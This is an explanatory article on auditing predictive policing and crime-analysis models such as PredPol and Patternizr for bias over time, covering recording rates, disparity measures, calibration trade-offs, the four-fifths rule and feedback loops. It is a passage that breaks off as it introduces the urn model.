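# Repeated bias audits of predictive policing and crime-analysis models as crime and recording practices change

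## What policing models predict and how an offence becomes data

Predictive policing uses statistics on past police records to estimate where crime will occur, who is likely to commit or suffer it, or which recorded offences share an offender. It became practical once police departments moved their crime reports into central databases, and it spread in the United States from the late 2000s. Critics object that using old police records carries past unequal treatment of racial groups and neighbourhoods into new police work. Some developers have responded with bias audits, which check whether a model's output or errors fall more heavily on some groups or areas than on others.

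A bias audit at launch describes the model as it was at that time. Crime then moves, victims report more or less of it, and officers patrol different streets. The model keeps using the records that result. How much a clean audit at launch establishes about later years depends largely on how an offence becomes a row in a police database and what the model does with that row.

### Three kinds of model

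A place-based model forecasts where and when crime will enter police records, usually to direct patrols. The best-known example is PredPol, which grew out of a collaboration between the Los Angeles Police Department (LAPD) and the University of California, Los Angeles, around 2010. Its developers applied a model of earthquake aftershocks to property crime. It outputs boxes on a map, each about 150 metres on a side. R Street Institute's *What Works in American Policing Part 6*, an overview of the evidence, describes PredPol as the most widely used software of its kind in the United States. The LAPD dropped PredPol in 2020. The product was later renamed Geolitica, and SoundThinking, the company behind the gunshot detector ShotSpotter, eventually took over its clients.

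The practice continued after the brand ended. SoundThinking now sells ResourceRouter, which produces daily patrol forecasts for a whole jurisdiction, and claims that adoption has more than doubled. Police in Worcester, Massachusetts, use it, according to *Worcester Police Department*, an entry in the Atlas of Surveillance, a public register of police technology. In Britain, the Home Office is sharing maps of knife-crime hot spots with 27 forces, at a precision of 0.1 square kilometres, according to Police Professional's *Forces to be given mapping technology to tackle knife crime hotspots* (2026). The UK government has also asked developers for a map that predicts where knife crime is likely across England and Wales. The target is to have it in operation by 2030, according to Biometric Update's *UK govt building on live facial recognition, announces predictive policing prototype*.

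Person-based models score individuals for their risk of offending or of becoming a victim. Chicago's police launched one, the Strategic Subject List, in 2012. According to R Street Institute, it scored residents from 0 to 500 on their likelihood of being "party to violence", as shooter or victim, and by 2016 more than 280,000 people had scores high enough to draw the department's attention. Chicago closed the programme in 2019; the city's inspector general faulted its unreliable scores and weak access controls, among other things. Los Angeles shut down its person-focused programme, LASER, the same year. In 2024 the sheriff's office in Pasco County, Florida, settled a civil-rights suit by agreeing to permanently end a scheme that flagged residents, including children, as likely offenders.

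Person-based flagging is still in use. *'Synthetic Suspicion' and the Perils of AI-Prompted Police Actions* (Laperruque, 2026) draws on reporting by the Associated Press and 404 Media to describe two current programmes in the United States. The Border Patrol scans licence-plate data for "suspicious" driving patterns and has those vehicles pulled over, and teams at the Department of Homeland Security select people for stops and searches based on their financial activity.

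A crime-analysis model supports investigation, for example by linking offences that may share an offender. The New York City Police Department (NYPD) has used one, Patternizr, since December 2016. *A Recommendation Engine to Aid in Identifying Crime Patterns*, by its developers Chohlas-Wood and Levine, explains how it works. An analyst picks one crime report, which the NYPD calls a complaint. The software compares it with the other complaints of the same type on file, gives each pair a similarity score between 0 and 1, and returns a ranked list. Patternizr has separate models for burglary, robbery and grand larceny (theft above a set value). Its list influences which cases detectives investigate together and which further offences they connect to a person they arrest, although it makes no forecasts. New York City's *LL35 Report 2025* (2026), the city's annual register of algorithmic tools,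 still lists Patternizr as in use.

### From hot-spot maps to aftershocks

The most common crime-prediction tools look for hot spots, which are small areas with high crime rates. *Self-exciting point processes with spatial covariates* (2017) names kernel density estimation as a usual way of finding them. The method is like placing a small heap of sand on a city map over the address of every burglary in the past year. Each heap is highest at the address and slopes down to nothing a few streets away. Where heaps overlap, their heights add up, and the tallest parts of the surface are the hot spots. The analyst has to choose how wide to make the heaps. Narrow heaps produce a map with spikes at single incidents, while wide ones spread the risk over whole districts.

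A plain map of this sort gives a burglary from eleven months ago the same weight as one from last night. That wastes information, because burglaries tend to come in runs: one break-in raises the risk nearby for a while, a pattern that criminologists call near-repeat victimisation. PredPol's model adds the runs to the map. Mohler, Short and colleagues (2015), in *Randomized controlled field trials of predictive policing*, give it as

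$$\lambda_n(t) = \mu_n + \sum_{t_n^i < t} \theta\,\omega\, e^{-\omega\,(t - t_n^i)}$$

The symbols mean the following.

- $\lambda_n(t)$ is the expected rate of new incidents in box $n$ at time $t$, say in incidents per day.
- $\mu_n$ is the background rate of that box. It does not vary with time, and it is high where the past year's records are dense.
- $t_n^i$ is the time of the $i$-th recorded incident in the box. The sum ($\Sigma$) runs over all incidents before $t$, so each one adds its own boost.
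- $\theta$ is the average number of further incidents that one incident directly sets off.
- $\omega$ is the speed at which the boost fades. The average delay between an incident and one that it sets off is $1/\omega$.
- $e^{-\omega(t - t_n^i)}$ is the fading itself, where $e$ is the constant 2.718…. This factor equals 1 at the moment of the incident and shrinks towards zero.

With made-up values of $\theta = 0.3$ and $\omega = 0.1$ per day, a burglary immediately raises the expected rate in its box by 0.03 burglaries per day. The increase halves after about a week. Over all later days, it adds up to 0.3 burglaries, which equals $\theta$.

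Nobody knows which burglaries are "background" and which are "aftershocks", so the software estimates this by alternating between two calculations. Starting from a guess at the parameters, it calculates the probability that each incident is background, which is $\mu_n$ divided by the total rate $\lambda_n$ at that moment, and splits the remaining probability among the earlier incidents that might have triggered it. It then uses those probabilities to recompute the parameters. $\theta$ becomes the average number of aftershocks per incident, $\omega$ the inverse of their average delay, and $\mu_n$ the expected number of background incidents in the box divided by the length of the period. The software repeats both steps until the estimates stabilise.

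Other versions keep this structure but change its parts. *A Review of Self-Exciting Spatio-Temporal Point Processes and Their Applications* (2017) describes one in which the background is a kernel density map and each past crime is weighted according to its type. *Likelihood-Free Estimation for Spatiotemporal Hawkes processes with missing data* (2025) considers a version in which the boost also spreads over the surrounding space, and tries to fit it when some crimes are missing from the data.

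Unrecorded crimes are a serious problem for all of these models. PredPol's formula has no term for race, income or anything else about residents, but every quantity in it comes from the dates and places of recorded incidents. PredPol therefore predicts where police will record incidents, "not where *crime* will happen", as Ensign, Friedler and colleagues (2017) put it in *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing*. Suppose that two boxes each have 20 burglaries a year, and that police record 16 in one and 8 in the other. The recording rate, meaning the share of offences committed that end up in police data, is 80% in the first box and 40% in the second. The model will forecast about twice as much burglary in the first box, which will match the police data but not the number of burglaries committed.

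### One burglary

If the owners of a flat in Los Angeles come home on Sunday night to a forced door and a missing laptop, they must first decide whether to call the police. If they call, the burglary becomes a reported incident, one that enters police data because a victim or witness told the police. If they don't, perhaps because they have no insurance to claim on or expect nothing from the police, the burglary is missing from the data and no later step can add it. The criminologist Charlotte Gill points out in the National Academies' workshop proceedings, *Law Enforcement Use of Predictive Policing Approaches* (2025), that a problem may worry a community a great deal and still be absent from official data if nobody contacts the police. Mohler and colleagues acknowledge that victims underreport every crime type in their trials.

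Next, an officer has to write it up. An NYPD complaint has fields for date and time, place, subcategory, method and suspect, along with a free-text narrative. For burglary the time is usually a range, since nobody was home; here it runs from Friday evening to Sunday night. Patternizr spreads ten points evenly over the range and averages the comparisons. PredPol's formula takes only a single time $t_n^i$, so someone must choose one or a default setting must supply it.

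The police then classify the offence, which can affect whether a model uses it. Had the burglar forced the door and fled, an officer might have recorded an attempted burglary or criminal damage. PredPol's developers ran trials in Los Angeles and in Kent, England, but criminal damage was a target crime only in Kent, so the same broken door could count towards the forecast there and be left out in Los Angeles. In New York, Patternizr at first covered only grand larceny, which, as Chohlas-Wood and Levine explain, differs from petit larceny only in the value of the stolen goods. An officer's estimate of what a phone was worth could therefore determine whether the theft was available for matching.

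In the Los Angeles trial, software on the police server sent the date, time, crime type and address of each new report to the developers' cloud servers every hour. It did not send the narrative, which might show, for example, that a burglar was the tenant's former partner and so unlikely to target the neighbours. A second program converted the address into map coordinates. Because the model made predictions for boxes the size of a city block, a small error in the coordinates can assign a burglary to the wrong box.

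A complaint needed one more human decision before it could be used to train Patternizr. The software learned from pairs of crimes that investigators had already linked into an official pattern, and from cases in which police had arrested the same person for several crimes of one type within two days. Investigators spend most of their limited time on recent complaints in their own precincts, so links between crimes far apart are scarcer in the training data than in reality. Chohlas-Wood and Levine accept that investigators have probably missed real matches.

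### One drug offence

When two people in a parked car exchange cash for a small bag of pills, neither will phone the police. A neighbour might, and the exchange would then also be a reported incident. But usually the offence enters the data only if officers come upon it, which makes it a discovered incident.

The police, rather than the victim, thus make the first decision. A commander decides which streets get a patrol. An officer decides whether to check the parked car, whether to search it and, having found the pills, whether to make an arrest or let the pair go with a warning that may never be recorded in the database. Someone then decides whether the offence is possession or dealing. The offence can go unrecorded at any of these points, and most drug offences go unrecorded at the first because no officer was there. These losses are smallest where there are the most patrols. Rashida Richardson,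 a legal scholar who spoke at the National Academies workshop, traced this to segregation in the United States, which concentrated social problems, and then police, in poorer neighbourhoods where few white people live.

Finally, whoever builds the model decides which recorded offences it uses. The Los Angeles trial did not include drug offences among its target crimes, so our two dealers would have had no effect on the next day's boxes. SoundThinking says in its *ResourceRouter Frequently Asked Questions* that its product takes the same precaution, leaving out misdemeanours and nuisance crimes and using crime types that the public typically calls in. This precaution is sound but limited. It removes the offences whose recording depends most on where officers are, but it does not correct for unreported crimes, such as the one at the flat whose owners never phoned. An arrest that a patrol model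 ignores can also still matter in other programmes. Chicago's inspector general objected that the Strategic Subject List programme attached consequences to arrests that never led to a conviction.

### How a forecast becomes a patrol, and a patrol becomes data

During the Los Angeles trial, the software re-estimated its parameters at four each morning using the latest 365 days of records, scored every box and kept the top 20 for each shift in each police division. Supervisors handed out printed maps at roll call. Officers were told to use their spare time to "get in the box" and to choose their own tactics there, and they logged their arrival and departure on their car's terminal.

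Only the twenty highest-scoring boxes in a division were selected for patrol, covering between 0.38% and 1.32% of its land at any one time. When scores are close, a few extra reports can therefore move a patrol from one block to another. Most boxes hardly moved, however. In the LAPD's Southwest Division, Mohler and colleagues found that on average 97% of the model's boxes were selected again the next day and 62% were still selected after thirty days.

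It is harder to determine what officers do with a forecast. At the same National Academies workshop, the law professor Elizabeth Joh called this the "handoff problem". An officer who has seen an area come up repeatedly may start going there on days when the software has not picked it, and records of the forecasts would not show this.

Whatever officers then find and record goes into the database and, if the crime type qualifies, is used in the next estimate. Re-estimating from newer records is called retraining, and it creates a feedback loop when some of those records come from patrols sent where the model predicted crime.

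Policing models are retrained on very different schedules. PredPol's parameters changed daily, as a new day of data replaced the oldest in its window. If the LAPD had made burglary easier to report in one district, the extra reports would have begun to move the boxes the next morning. Patternizr processes new complaints several times a day, but New York City still gives its training data as patterns from 2006 to 2015 and describes the 2025 update as "routine maintenance". It therefore compares burglaries using what it learned from links that detectives made more than ten years ago. A model can pick up a new bias from new records if it retrains every day, or go wrong because the records have changed if it stays fixed.

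### The check at launch and the checks after it

A first fairness assessment checks a model for disparities before or at launch. For Patternizr, Chohlas-Wood and Levine drew between 5 and 10 million pairs of complaints for each crime type. They compared how often suspect descriptions of each race appeared in pairs that scored above 0.5 and in random pairs. No race appeared more often in the high-scoring pairs than in the random ones. The result is clear, but the random pairs came from the same NYPD files. If victims more readily reported suspects of one race, or officers more readily recorded them, the skew would appear in both sets of pairs and cancel out.

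A repeated audit checks a model again for disparities, either on a schedule or after a defined event such as retraining or a change in how the public reports crime. Audits are repeated because a clean first result shows only that one test found no disparity in one version of the model, on records from one period. Later, the amount, type or location of crime may change, which is an offending shift. The recording rate or the classification of offences may also change, whether or not offending does, which is a recording shift. The feedback loop can alter the records even without any outside change.

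Later checks are difficult because a change in offending and a change in recording can look the same in the data. The number of burglaries on file is the number committed multiplied by the recording rate, and the police database holds only the product. If that number doubles in one district and the model sends twice as many patrols there, an auditor with only the database cannot tell whether burglars have become more active or victims have started reporting more burglaries. The district may therefore be getting extra patrols because of more reporting rather than more crime.

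## How demographic and geographic disparities are measured

To judge whether a district gets too many patrols, an auditor needs a benchmark for how many it should get. Researchers have used several benchmarks, which can lead to opposite conclusions about the same patrols. An invented city can illustrate this because, unlike in any real city, we know how many burglaries took place. The city has four districts and 100,000 residents in two groups, A and B. A place-based model divides 1,000 patrol hours a week among the districts.

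| District | Residents, group A | Residents, group B | People present by day | Burglaries committed in a year | Burglaries recorded | Weekly patrol hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hill | 4,000 | 36,000 | 25,000 | 150 | 120 | 200 |
| Mill | 24,000 | 6,000 | 20,000 | 400 | 160 | 360 |
| Dock | 10,000 | 10,000 | 15,000 | 250 | 100 | 200 |
| Centre | 2,000 | 8,000 | 40,000 | 200 | 120 | 240 |
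| City | 40,000 | 60,000 | 100,000 | 1,000 | 500 | 1,000 |

The recording rate is 80% in Hill, 60% in Centre and only 40% in Mill and Dock.

### Comparing two groups

A demographic disparity is a difference between population groups in police attention, risk scores or errors. To measure one, an auditor works out the same rate for both groups and then either subtracts or divides. Say the model marks Mill and Centre as tomorrow's hot spots. Those two districts are home to 26,000 of the 40,000 people in group A, a rate $r_A$ of 65%, and to 14,000 of the 60,000 in group B, a rate $r_B$ of 23.3%. Then

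$$r_A - r_B = 41.7 \text{ percentage points}, \qquad \frac{r_A}{r_B} = 2.8$$

Demographic disparity can be measured as the difference or ratio between the rates at which a model marks residents of different groups. When the rates are equal, which computer scientists call statistical parity, the difference is 0 and the ratio is 1. Wu and Frias-Martinez (2024), in *Improving the Fairness of Deep-Learning, Short-term Crime Prediction*, calculate these rates for four American cities. They count all residents of a census tract, a small area used for population statistics, as marked whenever their model marks the tract.

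The ratio is unreliable when the smaller rate is close to zero. If $r_A$ is 2% and $r_B$ falls from 1% to 0.001%, the difference grows from one percentage point to almost two, while the ratio rises from 2 to 2,000. *Unmasking Algorithmic Bias in Predictive Policing* (Barman and Barman, 2026) reports a ratio that averaged 15,714 over a simulated year in Baltimore, although the difference averaged 1.6 points.

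Averaging ratios over time adds another distortion. If group A's rate is ten times group B's in one month and a tenth of group B's in the next, the disparities are equally large in opposite directions, but the average ratio is 5.05. Readers can catch such cases if an audit prints both rates next to the ratio.

### Comparing areas

A geographic disparity is a difference between areas in police attention or errors, relative to a stated benchmark. The usual measure is the police-to-crime ratio, an area's share of police divided by its share of crime:

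$$\text{PCR}_i = \frac{P_i / P}{C_i / C}$$

Here $P_i$ is the number of patrol hours in area $i$, $C_i$ is the number of crimes there, and $P$ and $C$ are the city totals. Mill has 36% of the patrol hours and 32% of the recorded burglaries, so its ratio is 1.13. The ratio is 0.83 for Hill and exactly 1 for Dock and Centre.

Semsar, Waters and colleagues (2026), in *A Comparative Simulation Study of the Fairness and Accuracy of Predictive Policing*, use this ratio for neighbourhoods in Baltimore. Many neighbourhoods have no crime on a given day, which would make the denominator zero, so they add a small constant, $\varepsilon$, to every count. The ratio then depends heavily on the size of the constant. For example, in a city with 200 neighbourhoods, 40 officers and 100 crimes in a day, a neighbourhood with one officer and no crime has a ratio of about 245 if $\varepsilon$ is 0.01 and 22 if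 it is 0.1.

The Gini coefficient condenses the inequality among all areas into one number. Economists mostly use it for incomes. For $n$ areas with values $x_1$ to $x_n$, it is

$$G = \frac{\sum_i \sum_j |x_i - x_j|}{2n \sum_i x_i}$$

The numerator adds up the gaps between all pairs of areas, counting each pair twice. For the patrol hours in our city, the six gaps sum to 520, so $G = 1{,}040 / 8{,}000 = 0.13$. For the police-to-crime ratios, $G$ is 0.06. A value of 0 means all areas have the same value.

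The coefficient does not show which districts or groups receive more policing. If Hill and Mill swapped patrols, it would still be 0.13, although most of group A would then live in a district with far fewer police. Its maximum is $1 - 1/n$, where $n$ is the number of units compared. Semsar and colleagues compute it across neighbourhoods, but Barman and Barman compute it across three racial groups, where it cannot exceed 0.67, so their figures are not comparable. *FairSense* (2025), a method for analysing fairness over time, instead scores each district by its relative number of predicted hot spots and averages the percentage differences between pairs of districts, which also does not show which districts have more predicted hot spots.

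All of these numbers depend on where the boundaries are, which geographers call the modifiable areal unit problem. Suppose the council merges Hill and Mill. The new district has 56% of the patrol hours and 56% of the recorded burglaries, so its ratio is exactly 1. Dock and Centre were already at 1, so the Gini coefficient of the ratios falls to 0, and the measured disparity disappears even though no patrols have moved.

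The available data often determine which geographic boundaries an audit uses. Wu and Frias-Martinez used census tracts because their mobile-phone data on people's movements were available only by tract. An auditor can at least repeat the calculation with a second set of boundaries and keep both sets the same from one audit to the next.

### The choice of benchmark

So far, the benchmark that auditors compare police attention against has been recorded crime, but the same ratio works with other benchmarks in the denominator. Each entry below is a district's share of patrol hours divided by its share of the benchmark.

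| District | Residents | People present by day | Recorded burglaries | Burglaries committed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hill | 0.50 | 0.80 | 0.83 | 1.33 |
| Mill | 1.20 | 1.80 | 1.13 | 0.90 |
| Dock | 1.00 | 1.33 | 1.00 | 0.80 |
| Centre | 2.40 | 0.60 | 1.00 | 1.20 |
| Gini coefficient | 0.29 | 0.23 | 0.06 | 0.11 |

Mill, where most of group A lives, has more than its share of police by three of these benchmarks and less by the fourth. Centre has 2.4 times its share of police based on the number of people who sleep there, but 0.6 times based on the number there at noon.

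Inequality looks smallest when patrols are compared with recorded burglaries, because the model places patrols according to those records. This comparison mostly checks whether the model did what its designers intended. Recorded crime is also a partly circular benchmark for offences that officers discover themselves. Extra patrols in Mill would find more drug offences there, which would raise Mill's share of recorded crime and so lower its ratio.

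A comparison with the resident population avoids that circularity and shows how much policing residents experience. However, it assumes that crime is spread evenly across the population, and it works badly for places such as Centre, where most people on the street live elsewhere.

For offences that happen among passers-by, the people present are a better benchmark than residents. Rothbacher (2020), in *Discrimination, Fairness and Prediction in Policing*, examined arrests for fare evasion on the New York subway. Between October 2017 and June 2019, Black and Hispanic people made up 90% of those arrested and 70% of those ticketed. They were about 60% of the city's residents and also about 60% of its public transport commuters, who are the more relevant comparison. The disparity therefore does not come from using the wrong population, although neither population share measures who skipped the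 fare. Rothbacher also compared stations by arrests per 100,000 entries, so that busy stations would not look heavily policed just because more people used them. A midday count of people would be a poor benchmark for burglaries of homes at night.

When most people ask whether patrols are fair, they probably have in mind the crimes committed. *Fair Algorithms for Learning in Allocation Problems* (2018) defines fairness in these terms, so that someone who commits a crime should face the same chance of being caught in every district. But nobody has counts of all the crimes committed. Wu and Frias-Martinez say they have no ground truth for crime, and their model infers reporting rates from poverty, unemployment and other census figures.

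Small errors in such an estimate can reverse the result. Suppose an auditor estimates that 50% of burglaries in Mill are recorded when the true rate is 40%. From the 160 recorded burglaries, the auditor would calculate that 320 were committed instead of 400. Mill's share of the city's burglaries would then drop from 40% to about 35%, and its ratio would rise from 0.90 to 1.03. The auditor would conclude that Mill has slightly too many police when it has too few.

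American courts face the same difficulty in choosing a comparison population. *The four-fifths rule is not disparate impact* (Watkins and Chen, 2024) gives the example of women firefighters in Brooklyn. A court could compare their number with the number of women in Brooklyn or in all of New York City. Some plaintiffs have lost because they chose too broad a population. An auditor who can choose the benchmark after seeing the table above can pick one that gives the result they want, so auditors should choose the benchmark before they see the results and keep it the same in later audits.

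### Who lives in an area and whom the police stop there

Combining place-based police forecasts with census data can mismeasure racial disparity, because the people whom officers stop in a place may differ from those who live there. For example, if group A makes up 20% of Centre's residents but 50 of the 100 people officers stop there, an audit based on residents would attribute only 20 of the stops to that group.

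Semsar and colleagues use one form of the shortcut. They label each neighbourhood by its largest racial group, so one with 21 Black, 20 White and 10 Latino residents counts as Black. They then average the police-to-crime ratio separately for Black and White neighbourhoods and take the gap between the two averages. In our city, Dock is evenly split between groups A and B, so one new resident would decide its label. The gap between A and B districts, measured against burglaries committed, is 0.42 if Dock counts as A and 0.21 if it counts as B.

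Barman and Barman instead assign a race to each simulated crime by drawing at random from the census proportions of its neighbourhood. This avoids the need for race labels, but it gives all racial groups within a neighbourhood the same expected chance of detection, so it cannot show officers treating people of different races differently in the same place.

Rothbacher describes a lawsuit in which a former New York transit officer said that superiors had ordered him to ignore White and Asian fare evaders and concentrate on Black and Hispanic ones. To check whether officers followed such an order, an auditor needs records of individual stops that include the person's race, because a map of patrols would look the same either way.

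### False alarms and missed burglaries

Tomorrow comes, and the police record burglaries in Mill and Dock. The model had marked Mill and Centre. It was right about Mill, raised a false alarm in Centre, missed Dock and correctly left Hill unmarked. Using the method of Wu and Frias-Martinez, we can turn this into error rates for each group $g$ by counting residents:

$$\text{FPR}_g = \frac{FP_g}{FP_g + TN_g}, \qquad \text{FNR}_g = \frac{FN_g}{FN_g + TP_g}$$

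The false positive rate (FPR) is the share of a group's residents in districts without a recorded burglary whose district the model marked. $FP_g$ is the number of these residents in marked districts, and $TN_g$ is the number in unmarked districts. The false negative rate (FNR) is the share of the group's residents in districts with a recorded burglary whose district the model did not mark. $FN_g$ is the number of these residents in unmarked districts, and $TP_g$ is the number in marked districts.

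| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| False positive rate | 2,000 / 6,000 = 33% | 8,000 / 44,000 = 18% |
| False negative rate | 10,000 / 34,000 = 29% | 10,000 / 16,000 = 63% |

False alarms thus affect group A more, and missed burglaries affect group B more. False alarms can lead to over-policing, in which people face patrols, stops and searches that local crime does not justify. Missed burglaries can lead to under-protection, in which people get less help than local crime warrants.

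An audit has to track both false positive and false negative rates, because a model can score perfectly on one by failing on the other. A model that flagged no districts would have a false positive rate of zero for every group, but it would miss every district that should have been flagged, and none would get a patrol.

The same neighbourhood can suffer both harms. Semsar and colleagues trace the 2015 Baltimore protests, which followed Freddie Gray's death from injuries sustained in police custody, to heavy surveillance and wrongful arrests in Black neighbourhoods and to slow and insufficient responses to calls for help. A single measure of "police attention" would combine searches with responses to calls, so a neighbourhood with many searches and few answered calls could score as average.

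Researchers disagree about who is harmed when a model fails to predict crime. Wu and Frias-Martinez treat a higher false negative rate among White residents as a bias in their favour, because the model wrongly treats their areas as free of crime. A burglary victim in one of those areas would probably disagree. Barman and Barman describe a low ratio as "under-detection of Black residents", which could mean that police overlook crimes against them or that fewer of them get caught. Which interpretation is right depends on what officers do when they arrive, so an audit should report stops and searches separately from response times and solved cases.

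All these error rates are calculated as if police records were complete and accurate. Suppose there was also a burglary in Centre, but the victim never reported it. The forecast counted as a false alarm was then actually correct. With that burglary included, the false positive rate is 0% for both groups, so that disparity disappears, and group B's false negative rate falls from 63% to 42%.

When forecasts are checked against recorded crime, correct forecasts are more often counted as false alarms in districts with a low recording rate. Burglaries that the model missed are also more often counted as quiet days, which hides under-protection in places where people have stopped calling the police. Wu and Frias-Martinez ran into the same problem when they corrected their model for underreporting. Its accuracy fell, and they suggest this may be because they could measure accuracy only against reported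 crime.

### Why calibration and equal error rates conflict

Another common check is calibration, which asks whether a risk score means the same thing for every group. A score $S$ is calibrated if, for every value $s$ and every group $g$,

$$\Pr(Y = 1 \mid S = s,\ G = g) = s$$

Here $Y = 1$ means that the predicted event happened. In each group, 60% of the people with a score of 60% should go on to have the event. The analogous check for a place-based model is whether its forecast counts match the recorded counts. A forecast of 160 burglaries in Mill and 120 in Hill would match the records exactly but would miss 240 unrecorded burglaries in Mill and 30 in Hill.

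Suppose our city also has a person-based model. It scores 1,000 people from each group for the risk of arrest within a year, giving each person either 60% or 10%. Police then arrest 400 of the people from group A and 200 from group B.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| High score (60%) | 600 people, 360 arrested | 200 people, 120 arrested |
| Low score (10%) | 400 people, 40 arrested | 800 people, 80 arrested |
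| False positive rate | 240 / 600 = 40% | 80 / 800 = 10% |
| False negative rate | 40 / 400 = 10% | 80 / 200 = 40% |

The model is perfectly calibrated, but among people the police did not arrest, those in group A were four times as likely to have received a high score.

No cleverer model can avoid this. Barman and Barman credit the statistician Alexandra Chouldechova with formalising the conflict in 2017, and a short calculation shows why it arises. Let $p$ be a group's recorded base rate, the share of its members whom police arrest: 40% in group A and 20% in group B. Let $x$ be the average score of those arrested and $y$ the average score of the rest. In a calibrated model, the average score of the whole group must equal $p$, so

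$$p\,x + (1 - p)\,y = p, \qquad \text{which gives} \qquad \frac{y}{1 - x} = \frac{p}{1 - p}$$

If both groups had the same error rates, they would also have the same $x$ and $y$, and the left side of the last equation would be the same for both. But the right side is 0.67 for group A and 0.25 for group B, so the error rates must differ. The only exception is $x = 1$ and $y = 0$, where the model predicts every arrest without error and the fraction on the left is undefined. A model with many score levels is slightly less constrained because it can sometimes match the groups' error rates at one particular cut-off, but it still cannot match both $x$ and $y$.

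This matters for repeated audits because recorded base rates change. Suppose that at launch police arrested 20% of the people scored in both groups, so group A's figures in the table matched group B's. The model then passed the checks for both calibration and equal error rates. Later, police doubled their patrols in Mill, and the arrest rate in group A rose to 40% although nobody there behaved differently.

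If the developers retrain the model so that the same two scores are calibrated again, the false positive rate becomes 40% in group A and 10% in group B. If they leave the model alone and its error rates stay the same, it is no longer calibrated, because 80% of the high scorers in group A are now arrested, compared with 60% in group B. The model fails one of the two checks either way, and auditors cannot determine the cause from the failure alone.

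### The four-fifths threshold

Barman and Barman use a threshold of 0.8 to judge whether a ratio is too far from 1. This threshold, known as the four-fifths rule, comes from American employment law. Raghavan and Kim (2024), in *Limitations of the "Four-Fifths Rule" and Statistical Parity Tests for Measuring Fairness*, illustrate it with a procedure that selects 67% of Black applicants and 90% of White applicants for a benefit. The ratio is 0.74, which is below 0.8 and so counts as a sign of adverse impact.

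The 80% threshold was a compromise. Watkins and Chen trace it to guidance issued in California in 1972. They found no official reason for the figure, but an account from a meeting of the drafters says some wanted 70% and others wanted 90%. The drafters would have preferred a statistical test, but the officials who had to enforce the guidance could not carry one out.

Federal agencies adopted the 0.8 threshold in 1978 in their Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission was facing up to 80,000 investigations a year and needed a way to pick out the serious ones. The guidelines called the threshold a rule of thumb and allowed exceptions in both directions, partly because it ignores sample size. Raghavan and Kim explain that a ratio below 0.8 is neither necessary nor sufficient for a court to find disparate impact, the legal term for a neutral-looking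 practice that unjustifiably disadvantages a protected group.

The four-fifths threshold never became a general rule of civil-rights law. Watkins and Chen point out that the Justice Department, in its manual on Title VI, the law against discrimination in federally funded programmes, warns that the rule does not suit every disparity. The rule entered computer science when researchers turned it into a formula they called "disparate impact", and fairness-checking software toolkits then spread it further.

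Even its place in employment law is now in doubt. On June 9, 2026, the Justice Department issued a legal opinion that the Uniform Guidelines are unlawful and unconstitutional. The federal personnel agency, OPM (2026), then announced that it was removing references to them from its hiring regulations. That change took effect on July 31, according to NT Lakis' *OPM Removes Uniform Guidelines References from Federal Hiring Regulations* (2026). The National Law Review reported that the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission also planned to rescind its part of the guidelines, with final action projected for November.

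In policing, the 0.8 threshold is therefore only a convention, and it fits poorly because it comes from hiring, where people want to be selected. A police model often selects people for something they would rather avoid. In our city, the model marked the homes of 65% of group A and 23% of group B. An auditor who copied the hiring test and checked only whether the ratio of A to B was below 0.8 would get 2.8 and see no problem for group A.

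Dividing B by A gives 0.36, which fails, but the result also depends on whether the auditor counts the people living inside PredPol's boxes or outside them. The boxes covered so little of Los Angeles that most people lived outside them. If 2% of group A and 1% of group B live inside such boxes, the ratio of B to A is 0.5, which fails the test. If the auditor counts the people outside instead, the shares are 98% and 99%, and the same patrols pass with a ratio of A to B of 0.99.

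## Mathematical results on how a fair start can become unfair

A place-based model that sends patrols fairly at launch can become unfair through an offending shift, a recording shift or a feedback loop. Simple arithmetic gives the effects of the two shifts, but a feedback loop builds up day by day and requires more mathematics.

### Shifts in offending and in recording

In a hypothetical example, districts A and B each have 1,000 burglaries a year. Police record half of the burglaries in each district and split their patrols equally between the two. The police-to-crime ratio is then 1 in both districts, whether we count all burglaries committed or only the recorded ones.

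Now suppose that the recording rate falls to 40% in A and rises to 60% in B. Residents may have become less willing to report crime in A and more willing in B. Their willingness depends on whether they see the police as legitimate, according to research reviewed in *Permanent and transitory crime risk in variable-density hot spot analysis* (2025), and it varies between places and over time. Recording rates can also depend on access to reporting channels, the intensity of policing and how institutions classify offences, according to *Urban Representation Learning for Identifying Potential Disparities in Crime Reporting* (2026).

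Police records now contain 400 burglaries in A and 600 in B. If the model is retrained and patrols are assigned in proportion to the records, A gets 40% of patrols and B gets 60%. The ratio of patrol share to recorded crime share is still 1.0 in both districts. But each district still has half of the actual burglaries, so the ratios measured against true crime are 0.40 / 0.50 = 0.8 in A and 0.60 / 0.50 = 1.2 in B.

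Suppose instead that recording stays at 50% and patrols do not change, but true crime shifts to 1,200 burglaries in A and 800 in B. The ratios become 0.50 / 0.60 = 0.83 in A and 0.50 / 0.40 = 1.25 in B.

In both cases the result depends on whether the patrols move:

| What changes | What the patrols do | Ratios against recorded crime (A, B) | Ratios against true crime (A, B) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recording | Follow the records | 1.00, 1.00 | 0.80, 1.20 |
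| Recording | Stay put | 1.25, 0.83 | 1.00, 1.00 |
| Offending | Follow the records | 1.00, 1.00 | 1.00, 1.00 |
| Offending | Stay put | 0.83, 1.25 | 0.83, 1.25 |

Retraining the model removes the disparity caused by a change in offending, but creates one after a change in recording. Leaving the model alone does the opposite, so no retraining schedule protects a force from both. An auditor who has only recorded crime gets the right answer after a change in offending and the wrong one after a change in recording, when a retrained model passes although A has too few patrols and an unchanged model fails although nothing is wrong. If offending and recording change together, the two changes can cancel out in the records.

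### The urn model

Ensign and colleagues used an urn model, a standard tool in probability theory, to study what a feedback loop does when nothing else in the city changes. Eggenberger and Pólya introduced the classic version in 1923 as a simple model of contagion. The urn starts with one white and one black ball. Someone draws a ball, puts it back with another of the same colour, and repeats, so each white ball drawn makes white more likely on the next draw.

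The policing version has one officer and two areas, A and B. Each ball is a crime record, red for A and black for B. Each day the officer draws a ball and patrols the area of that colour, so an area with 60% of the records gets a patrol on about 60% of days. The officer discovers an offence with probability $\lambda_A$ in area A and $\lambda_B$ in area B. The drawn ball always goes back into the urn, along with a new ball of the same colour if the officer discovered an offence. For now, only incidents the officer discovers are recorded.

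Ensign and colleagues' goal is for each area's percentage of the police to equal its percentage of true crime, which makes the police-to-crime ratio 1.

### When both areas have the same crime rate

Suppose first that $\lambda_A = \lambda_B$. Days when nothing is found leave the urn unchanged and only slow the process, so ignoring them gives the classic urn model.

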